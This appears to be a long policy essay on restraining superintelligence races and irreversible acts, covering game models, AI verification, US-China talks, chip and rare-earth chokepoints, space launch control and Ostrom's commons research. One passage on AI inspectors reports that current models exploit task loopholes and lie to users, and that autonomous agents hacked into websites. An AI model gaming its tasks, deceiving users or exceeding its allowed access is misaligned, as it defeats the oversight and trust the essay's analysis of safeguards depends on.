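Verifying a halt achieves little unless the powers want one. Roussel and colleagues built their two-state model to find when each state would. The model includes the cost of losing control (C, measured against a safe victory worth 1), the capability gap between the states, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, and the winner's advantage W. When W is 1 the winner takes everything, and when it is 0 the loser does just as well. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 but develops more slowly. A state that races has a safety level of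 0.85, which is the source of the 15% risk of catastrophe.

These quantities produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would. In Subversion, the leading state pauses, but the trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

A simplified version, with invented odds and a winner who takes everything, shows where the boundaries come from. If two states are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning when both race or neither does, and a state that races alone wins 95% of the time. If one state is ahead, it wins 90% of the time when both race or neither does, 99% when it races alone and 50% when only its rival races.

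| Cost of losing control (C) | Two equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 4 | Trust | Subversion |
| 10 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 60 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

For equal states, Trust applies when C is between about 2.2 and 50. A state that knows its rival is racing gains almost no safety by pausing, because the rival will probably win and bring the 15% risk anyway. With C at 4, two equal states would each expect 0.5 from pausing together and −0.175 from racing together, yet they could still race out of mistrust. AI verification would be most useful in Trust, because each side only needs to know that the other has stopped. In Preemption, a power would race even if it could see that its rival had stopped, so the powers would also need a penalty or a share of the prize.

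A joint pause is also easier to sustain when losing the race is less bad. If W falls to 0.5, so that the loser of a safe race still gets half of what the winner gets, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C passes about 0.6 instead of 2.2. The states could lower W by agreeing in advance to share the benefits.

In the full model, Roussel and colleagues found that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions, since neither state can be confident of winning a sprint. This uncertainty will shrink as the technology gets closer, so a moratorium may become harder to sustain unless fear of losing control grows faster.

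The paper argues that this fear is growing, citing statements by researchers and polls such as one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are only indirect evidence about the two leaders whose choices matter most. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump recently called the technology "almost completely good". The paper is also a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it considers only two players, leaving out anyone else who could defect from a pact between them.

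In the model, the powers would lose their reason for restraint once researchers had made superintelligence safe. The halt in MIRI's draft would end at the same point. By then the powers might be able to build Dyson swarms within decades, and a launch would endanger others far more than the power that launched. To sustain a long reflection, the powers would need a new agreement ready before the old one lapsed, while both sides still had reason to fear the race.

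### Where the checking could fail

An AI system that inspects for violations must itself be inspected. Its builder could secretly make it favor one side, and a government that found a flaw in a rival's inspector might exploit it without telling anyone. If each side builds its own inspector and both examine the same evidence, they don't need a neutral one. If each inspector misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, only 1% will escape both. But if both inspectors come from the same model or learned from the same data, the figure could stay near 10%. Because any AI inspector would also need inspecting, verification has to end with something people can check by hand, such as a seal on a rack of chips or a meter on a power line.

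Misaligned AI would be a harder problem, because the inspector and the system under inspection might both be unreliable in ways that suit neither government. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI recently acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Treaty-following agents would face much stronger pressure, including deliberate attempts by their own governments to talk them out of obeying the treaty. For now it would be reckless to rely on them alone, and it seems more defensible to use them as one safeguard among several, with humans holding the physical controls.

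Governments could also conceal AI projects on chips that nobody tracked. A cluster within the 16-chip limit is too slow today, but better algorithms would speed it up. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, those 16 chips could reproduce a result that once took 10²⁴ operations in about 80 days after two years, and in nine days after four. Lower thresholds would help for a while but would require monitoring more ordinary users. The draft's restrictions on research target algorithmic progress directly, but they are its hardest part to verify, since an important idea may need only a few people and a small experiment.

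Even perfect verification would not settle the dispute over relative power. A halt freezes the current ranking, and a government that is behind may refuse to accept its place, while one that is ahead may refuse to give up its lead. Inspectors can prove that nobody has cheated, but that does not settle who should have what when the halt ends, which is the commitment problem again.

AI systems that carry out a bargain might work better than ones that only monitor it. In the earlier example, a growing power that could later secure 70% of the future could credibly promise its rival only 30%, and the rival launched to get 35%. If the AI systems running the growing power's industry would refuse to help it take more than 60%, it could credibly promise 40%, and the rival would wait. The bargain would hold only while the growing power could not replace those systems, so the rival would need to inspect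 their training for as long as the promise lasted.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have not agreed to anything close to either design. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They had already held a first exchange that month within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

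The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country broke into another's power grid, the first country's government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack. But the two sides have not published a definition of an incident. The Straits Times quotes an investor who asks who would answer the call, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told the paper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Cold War offers a little more hope, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later.

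US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had previously insisted that regulation would help China win.

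Bessent also said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be difficult to verify because a commander who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is formally involved in each decision, and an inspector could distinguish this from real involvement only by watching how the army fights.

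The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had suggested that the two sides might agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. Reporting rules would be far easier to accept than a count of every advanced chip, but they would depend on each government admitting its own failures, and a government whose secret project had gone wrong would have the strongest reason to hide it.

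## Control of scarce inputs such as chips, uranium and launch capacity

A supplier can restrain a government, even one that hides its failures, by withholding something it needs. This doesn't interfere with the government's laws, army or leaders. It also restrains companies and states that become capable of irreversible action later, because they will need the same input.

Controlling a scarce input can prevent a forbidden act only under four conditions. Every method of carrying out the act must require the input. The input must have few suppliers, and they must agree on whom to refuse. Substitutes must take a long time to build, because the control ends once one is ready. Finally, suppliers must be able to see or meter how buyers use the input, since nearly every input worth controlling also has harmless uses.

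Farrell and Newman (2019) call the exploitation of such positions weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Networks tend to concentrate because newcomers prefer to join where most others already are. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, grew from about 500 users in 1977 to about 11,000 by 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

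A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions able to use it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could gather information from the internet companies on its territory but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off. Where several states hold the hubs, they have to act together. SWIFT is based in Belgium, so the United States needed European agreement to cut countries off from it. Oil has no single point of control because many countries sell it.

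### Uranium and the suppliers' cartel

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to try to control the world market in uranium ore (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. In December 1945, Groves estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). But the Trust's share was only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that a government could mine if it ignored cost. Groves judged Soviet ore far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

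The Soviet government disregarded cost. It mined poor ore at home and in Eastern Europe, partly with forced labour, and its troops had found about 100 tons of uranium in Germany, the amount Groves considered a practicable minimum for an atomic project. The first Soviet test came in 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton, a historian of scientific intelligence. The Trust had counted only the uranium that rivals could mine at a reasonable price, when it needed to count all they could mine.

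Metering ore is also a poor way to control uranium use, because a bomb needs far less of it than a reactor does. A large power reactor needs fuel made from roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, while about six tonnes, enriched to weapons grade, are enough for one bomb. Enrichment plants were a better control point because they were few and difficult to build. In the 1960s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries bought for power stations. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, which gave customers another reason to turn to the plants that European consortia were building.

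India tested a nuclear device the same year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European consortium, had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His agents bought many of the parts from European companies, and Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Group's rules did not cover equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses until 1992.

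Supplier controls therefore seem to have delayed a determined state with stolen designs by about a decade. They worked better against less skilled states. Libya bought centrifuges from Khan's network for several years but had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its programme in 2003. The suppliers also made exceptions for strategic reasons. In 2008 they exempted India from a central rule at the request of the United States.

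### Advanced chips

The supply chain for AI chips is even narrower. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies those processors with data. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, and tightened its limits on HBM in December 2024.

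These controls have kept Chinese production far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. If it had only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay near 1% through 2028. Each Huawei chip is also weaker. DeepSeek researchers cited by CFR, an American think tank, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

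Fabrication was the first bottleneck, and China has partly overcome it. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC despite the controls. SemiAnalysis put the capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and expected 80,000 by 2027. The Decoder also notes that Japan and the Netherlands were slow to match the American rules, which supports Farrell and Newman's point about shared hubs.

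Memory is now the tighter limit. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei ships chips with HBM from a manufacturer it has not named. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has reportedly begun trial production without EUV machines. In September, CNews, citing Reuters, reported that a memory shortage had raised the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20–50% in two months. Even so, Huawei has moved its next flagship chip forward to early 2027, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current model, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

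Chinese developers have access to more computing power than Huawei supplies, because they can rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented capacity could reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China.

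A chip's seller learns little about how it is later used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on verifying end use, detecting diversion through third countries and preventing access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide the means to do so. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for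 American companies.

The rule's limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could reach the upper training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days, so the rule would stop the largest training runs but permit many that a halt on superintelligence would forbid.

Computing power is also only one input to AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the chip controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and that Chinese developers adapted by building models that need less computing. A Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that scarcity may even have sped up their progress. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the same engineers would have done with more chips. The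 controls have clearly limited the quantity of chips available to China, but there is much less evidence that they have limited what Chinese models can do.

The US government has also begun to control finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. But anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, needs nothing more from the supplier except chips to run the model.

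### Rare earths as a counter-control

China also controls a chokepoint in rare earths, which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. It mines about 60% of the world's supply and refines 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, widely seen as retaliation for new American restrictions on chips. After President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to the authority the United States has long claimed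 over chips.

Each time, China's control of rare earths led the United States to make concessions, including on its own export controls. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

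The truce is short and partial. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the new controls only to 10 January 2027. Its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, suspended a year earlier, will stay suspended until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that licensing for the first seven rare earths continues, as does a ban on exports for American military use. Washington issued its new chip rule a week after the first extension, and nine days later announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Neither government's leverage has stopped the other from taking new measures, and both have used that leverage mostly to bargain over trade.

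### One supplier or several vetoes

A single supplier of a vital input resembles a hegemon, since it can restrain everyone except itself. Several suppliers of different inputs can also restrain one another. If one power controls the chips and another the magnets, neither can carry out a forbidden act that needs both on its own.

Mutual vetoes would reverse the weakest-link problem, because one restrained power could stop the others. Suppose each of five powers has a 0.1% chance of wanting to defect in a given year, and an irreversible act needs inputs from any two of them. If the powers decide independently, there is about a 99% chance that no two will want to defect in the same year over 1,000 years, compared with a 0.7% chance of avoiding the act when each can act alone. But if every power has its own supply after a century, the chance of avoiding the act for the full 1,000 years falls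 to about 1%.

Whether a power builds its own supply depends on how often it expects to be cut off. If each cut-off would cost it 100, building a substitute would cost 200, and it discounts the future by 5% a year, building is worthwhile once the yearly risk of a cut-off exceeds 10%. At a discount rate of 1%, the threshold is 2%. Patient powers are therefore the quickest to escape their dependence on others, although they are also the best at keeping agreements enforced by retaliation.

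Farrell and Newman report that an American ban on the Chinese company ZTE appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They expect a state to stay in a network only while it gains more than it loses by staying, and they think America's allies are the most likely to build a rival network if Washington abuses its position.

Mutual vetoes probably make restraint more stable when suppliers cut off inputs only for acts that everyone has agreed to forbid, when each depends on the others about equally, and when cutting off a rival hurts the supplier too. A tariff dispute does not reliably meet any of these conditions. Vetoes become dangerous when one side is about to become self-sufficient. If China expected to make enough high-bandwidth memory by 2030 while America still needed Chinese rare earths, Washington would have a reason to use its leverage before then,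 a form of the commitment problem.

### When substitutes take months

Advanced AI would weaken the third condition, that substitutes take a long time to build. Suppose a new supply chain takes ten years, eight for research and testing and two for construction. If AI makes the research and testing ten times as fast, the total falls to 2.8 years. If robots also make construction ten times as fast, it falls to one year. A supplier that needed a year to notice the project and agree on a response would then have no leverage left.

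Raw materials would also offer less control. Groves's group held 97% of uranium output but only 35% of the low-grade deposits, which matter once the cost of mining is ignored. Cheap robotic labour would make it worthwhile for every power to mine poor ores and develop unusual materials.

Control of chips may last longer than control of other inputs because the AI that would develop substitutes runs on chips. A power with a quarter of its rival's computing capacity would probably be slower to design new chips or memory. But Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more likely supply chain bottlenecks are to loosen. The best use of the present chokepoint may be to bring both sides to a treaty while it lasts.

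### Control points in space

Control of launch sites would work only until some power had industry off the Earth. Until then, launches look fairly easy to control, because infrared satellites can detect the exhaust of a large rocket within seconds and few countries can put heavy payloads into orbit. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the builders need nothing more from Earth once the first solar panels are on Mercury. A few launches disguised as research missions might be enough to reach that stage.

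Energy would be a more durable control point, because no invention can reduce the energy that a given mass carries at a given speed.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Least energy to launch one tonne | Time a 1-gigawatt power station would need | Travel time to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 TWh | 52 days | about 425 years |
| 10% | 126 TWh | 14 years | about 42 years |
| 80% | 16,600 TWh | 1,900 years | about 5 years |

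*Launch mass includes any fuel for braking; losses would raise every figure*

The energy needed rises with speed, so metering electricity use would be most likely to detect the launches that pursuers could not overtake. Slow probes would be harder to detect, but the other powers would have longer to catch them. Metering loses this advantage if probes are very small. Launching 100 grams at 10% of light speed takes the output of a 1-gigawatt station for about 13 hours, and no inspector would notice that in a country's total consumption.

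Economic growth would also make launches harder to detect. Launching one tonne at 80% of light speed would use more than half the electricity the world now generates in a year. If generation grew by 3% a year, the same launch would use 1% of the annual total after about 135 years. If it grew by 70% a year, reaching that point would take less than eight years.

Large accelerators might be the best control point. A magnetic launcher that accelerated a probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 450,000 kilometres long to reach 10% of light speed, longer than the distance to the Moon. It would have few peaceful uses and be impossible to hide. Members would give up very little by banning such launchers, unlike with a ban on solar collectors. A power could instead use fusion rockets or light sails pushed by lasers, so inspectors would also need to monitor rocket fuel and large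 laser arrays.

Splitting control of these inputs would only help if each launch needed more than one owner's consent. Five powers that each owned a fifth of a solar swarm could each launch alone, but more slowly. If one power owned the collectors and another the equipment that transmitted their energy, both would have to agree, until either could build the part it lacked. Since a solar swarm would grow most at the end, a power that waited for a rival's industry to look threatening might have less than four years to stop it.

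## Many overlapping authorities in place of one

Separate bodies could count solar collectors, license launches and settle disputes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied much smaller arrangements of this kind and found that many had lasted for generations with nobody in overall charge.

Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users will ruin such a resource unless a government takes it over or divides it into private property. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) gives a counterexample from the grasslands of northern Asia. Mongolia let herders keep moving between seasonal pastures under their traditional group rules. Russia and China settled them in state collectives,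 and China later divided the land among households. About three-quarters of the pasture has degraded in the Russian part, more than a third in the Chinese part, and a tenth in the Mongolian part.

### Irrigation in Nepal

Nepal allows a closer comparison, because farmers run some of its irrigation systems and the government runs others. The farmers build with mud, stone and trees, and the government with concrete and steel. Researchers compared 97 farmer-run systems with 21 government-run ones by cropping intensity, which is 100% when all the land is in full use for one season and 300% when it is in full use for three. Near the source of the water, cropping intensity was 246% in the farmers' systems and 208% in the government's. At the far end, where water is most likely to run short, it was 237% and 182%.

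The government systems delivered less water to the far end even after the researchers allowed for size, slope, farmers' incomes and other sources of water. In one case, the government replaced five farmer-run systems with a single modern one, Chiregad. Its designers studied the engineering but not the rules the farmers had used, and the new system has never reliably supplied more than two of the five villages.

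A likely explanation is that mud and stone need constant repair. Farmers near the source needed the labour of those downstream, who had little reason to work unless they got water. Concrete made that labour less necessary, so the downstream farmers lost their bargaining power.

### Eight principles and how well they hold

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight design principles that long-lived institutions of this kind tended to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the list against 91 later studies, scoring each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork.

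They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and noted which principles each one met. They split three of the principles into two parts each, which gives eleven rows.

| Principle | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who may use the resource | 79% | 8% |
| 1b. Clear limits to the resource itself | 71% | 36% |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 80% | 0% |
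| 2b. Benefits match contributions | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 74% | 27% |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% | 14% |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Layers of organisation, smaller within larger | 68% | 36% |

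*Calculated from the published counts; each row covers only the 22 to 63 cases that reported on that principle*

Accountable monitors have the strongest record, with 27 successes in 28 cases. The eighth principle, which is the closest to overlapping authority, has one of the weakest records, and its link with success was significant only at the 10% level. Of the 20 failures with data on layers of organisation, 13 had them.

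These are also correlations, and causation can run in the opposite direction. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Other critics think the first principle is too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share zones with neighbouring groups and negotiate access as they go.

### Polycentric governance and the climate

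Polycentric governance means rule-making by many overlapping authorities at different scales, with none in charge of all the others. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe metropolitan areas, where reformers saw the many small governments as chaos. Elinor Ostrom's group later compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods and never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than smaller ones in the same area.

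Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the idea to greenhouse gases. Governments had not agreed on an enforceable treaty, and she argued that doing nothing until they did was the riskiest course. Cities, companies and households could start at once, because many emissions cuts also bring local benefits such as lower heating bills and cleaner air. Different places could try different policies and copy those that worked. People who met repeatedly, as neighbours or in a network of mayors, could learn whom to trust and would then be more willing to bear costs themselves. By 2010, the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below their 1990 level.

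She also described how such a patchwork can fail. Factories may move to places with laxer rules, which is known as leakage, and companies may exploit the rules. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set national limits on emissions, let companies in poorer countries earn credits for cutting theirs. Almost 30% of the credits came from destroying a single gas, HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerants, and some seem to have made the gas mainly to destroy it. A study of 93 projects found that most of the consultants who certified them lacked the necessary knowledge.

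Ostrom called a treaty a vital missing step and did not think local efforts could replace it. By 2023 the European Union had cut its emissions by more than a third from their 1990 level, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than a tenth higher in 2024 than in 2010. Local efforts probably kept global emissions lower than they would have been, which helps because the harm depends on the total.

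### What made the ozone treaty work

The best global success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, compare it with climate agreements, which had not yet had any effect. Before 1987, the concentration of the main ozone-depleting gases was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. The rise slowed by the early 1990s, and the concentration then appeared to stabilise.

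The Montreal Protocol forbids its members to trade in the controlled gases with countries outside it. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as more countries joined. Scott Barrett gives this threat much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership, which now includes every member of the United Nations. Substitutes for the gases were also fairly cheap, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for them. National agencies and companies did most of the work of phasing out the gases, but under one rule that penalised outsiders, so the treaty is better evidence for a common rule with many enforcers than for overlapping authorities alone.

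The Montreal Protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that members had agreed to stop producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The breach probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### Which principles carry over to the globe

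*Revisiting the Commons* lists several reasons why lessons from villages that manage shared resources may not transfer to the whole world. Global resources have billions of users, with different cultures and unequal wealth. These resources affect one another in complicated ways, and conditions change too fast for people to learn by doing. Treaties also need each government's consent, so a reluctant government can hold out for special privileges. Finally, villagers who ruined a fishery could once move elsewhere, but humanity has only one planet to experiment with. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives a more optimistic view, arguing that the logic is similar at both scales and that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation.

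Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, drops the first of the eight principles because drawing boundaries around the users of the atmosphere makes little sense. He thinks the second, fitting rules to local conditions, might apply, and he keeps the other six with some changes. Monitors must be independent of the largest users, who have a reason to under-report. Higher authorities should help lower ones make rules, and may have to restrict them where they could shift harm onto others. He also recommends that the parties invest in science, involve the public in interpreting it, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. He offers the revised list for the risks of emerging technologies as well as for natural resources.

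Irreversible actions share some features with both the local and the global commons that Stern compares. As with village irrigation, only a few actors might be capable of them, and those actors would know what they were doing, whereas most people who damage the climate do so as a by-product of something else. But as with the climate, the harm would fall largely on outsiders and later generations, and nobody could learn from a mistake. Stern notes that some global damage leaves "no second chance", since carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least 1,000 years and extinction is permanent.

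Dietz and colleagues also say that a commons is easier to govern when monitoring is cheap, change is moderate, users meet often and support enforcement, and outsiders are easy to keep out. Five powers could meet often, and large launchers would be easy to watch. However, advanced AI would make change very fast, and the five could not easily stop a sixth from acquiring the same technology.

### Rival authorities in space

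Outer space already has several overlapping authorities, though they are not well coordinated. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, explains that no spacefaring nation would accept an international body supervising its activities. Only a handful of states joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, none of them a spacefaring power. Governments have relied on voluntary arrangements instead. By December 2025, 59 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, while China and Russia were planning their own lunar station. Officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to follow the United Nations' voluntary guidelines.

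The Outer Space Treaty bans appropriating territory but doesn't define "appropriation". The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws letting companies own the resources they extract, and other states dispute that this is legal. A company that failed to get a licence in one country could look for another that interprets the treaty more generously. This is Ostrom's leakage problem, and it would be much more serious for an interstellar launch, because one lenient country would be enough to let the launch go ahead.

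Sandler proposes a Conference of the Parties for the Outer Space Treaty, a regular meeting like those of the climate treaties. Its members could interpret the treaty's terms by consensus, and these interpretations would carry legal weight without new ratifications. For example, the conference could decide that nobody can give a self-copying probe the continuous supervision that the treaty requires for private missions, so no government may license a private one. States' own probes would need a separate rule.

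Consensus among more than 110 parties would be hard to reach, and compliance would be harder. Climate conferences have produced many rules, but emissions have kept rising, which Sandler attributes to the high cost of changing energy systems. A ban on interstellar launches would probably be easy to adopt while nobody can launch, but like the ban on territorial claims, it would not really be tested until somebody could break it.

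### Where one failure is enough

Dietz and colleagues advise commons institutions to tolerate modest violations and punish first offenders lightly. This works in Maine's lobster fishery, where users helped shape the rules and compliance is very high, because a few illegal traps do not destroy the stock. The same leniency would not work for a power that launched self-copying probes, because a single launch could not be undone.

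The case for many authorities also weakens when a single failure would be disastrous for everyone. Ostrom and colleagues observe that letting separate communities experiment does not make any one of them less likely to fail, but greatly reduces the chance that all of them will. Suppose ten communities each have an independent 10% chance of ruining their own fishery. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. A country that depends on fish is mainly concerned with the chance that every fishery fails, but a long reflection could be ended by one failure, so the 65% figure is the relevant one.

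Authorities with overlapping jurisdictions would prevent irreversible action better than authorities with separate ones. If ten bodies watched the same launch site and any one of them could stop a launch, all ten would have to fail for a probe to be launched wrongly. But each power would have to let foreign bodies overrule it on its own territory, and Sandler's account suggests that no spacefaring state is ready to do so.

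Graduated penalties could still help if they applied to the preparations. A late report or a refused inspection might bring a warning, an undeclared solar collector a fine, and a half-built launcher a trade embargo or sabotage. If a launch needed five preparatory steps and inspectors had a 60% chance of noticing each, about 99% of attempts would be detected before launch, slightly more than the 98% that the five powers had to stop in the earlier calculation. But a government able to hide the first step could probably hide the others too, and the other powers would still have to act on what the inspectors found.

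Many authorities could also do much of the checking. Monitors who answer to those at risk have the best record in the case studies, and several inspectorates with different funders would be harder to corrupt than one and could correct one another's mistakes. Canada's northern cod collapsed after government scientists relied on catches from offshore fleets and ignored inshore fishers, who were landing ever-smaller fish and doubted the official estimates. A single world inspectorate could overlook a warning in the same way, but if there were several, another might publish it. If a quarrel between two great powers shut down one inspectorate, the others could carry on.

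Local authorities could also make the restraint more legitimate. Ostrom found that people comply more readily, and at lower cost, when they think officials are fair and effective. When outsiders impose rules without consultation, enforcement can become a game of "cops and robbers". Governments and companies that helped write the inspection rules would probably resist them less. Cities and countries could also keep experimenting with their own laws and ways of life during the reflection, as long as the experiments were reversible.

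Other decisions would have to be the same everywhere. The powers would need a single list of forbidden actions that applied to newcomers too. They would also have to agree in advance who could stop a launch and on what evidence, since ten authorities might spend months arguing while a launcher neared completion. Finally, they would have to decide jointly when to end the reflection. If each authority could end it for its own members, the first to do so could launch while the others were still deliberating.
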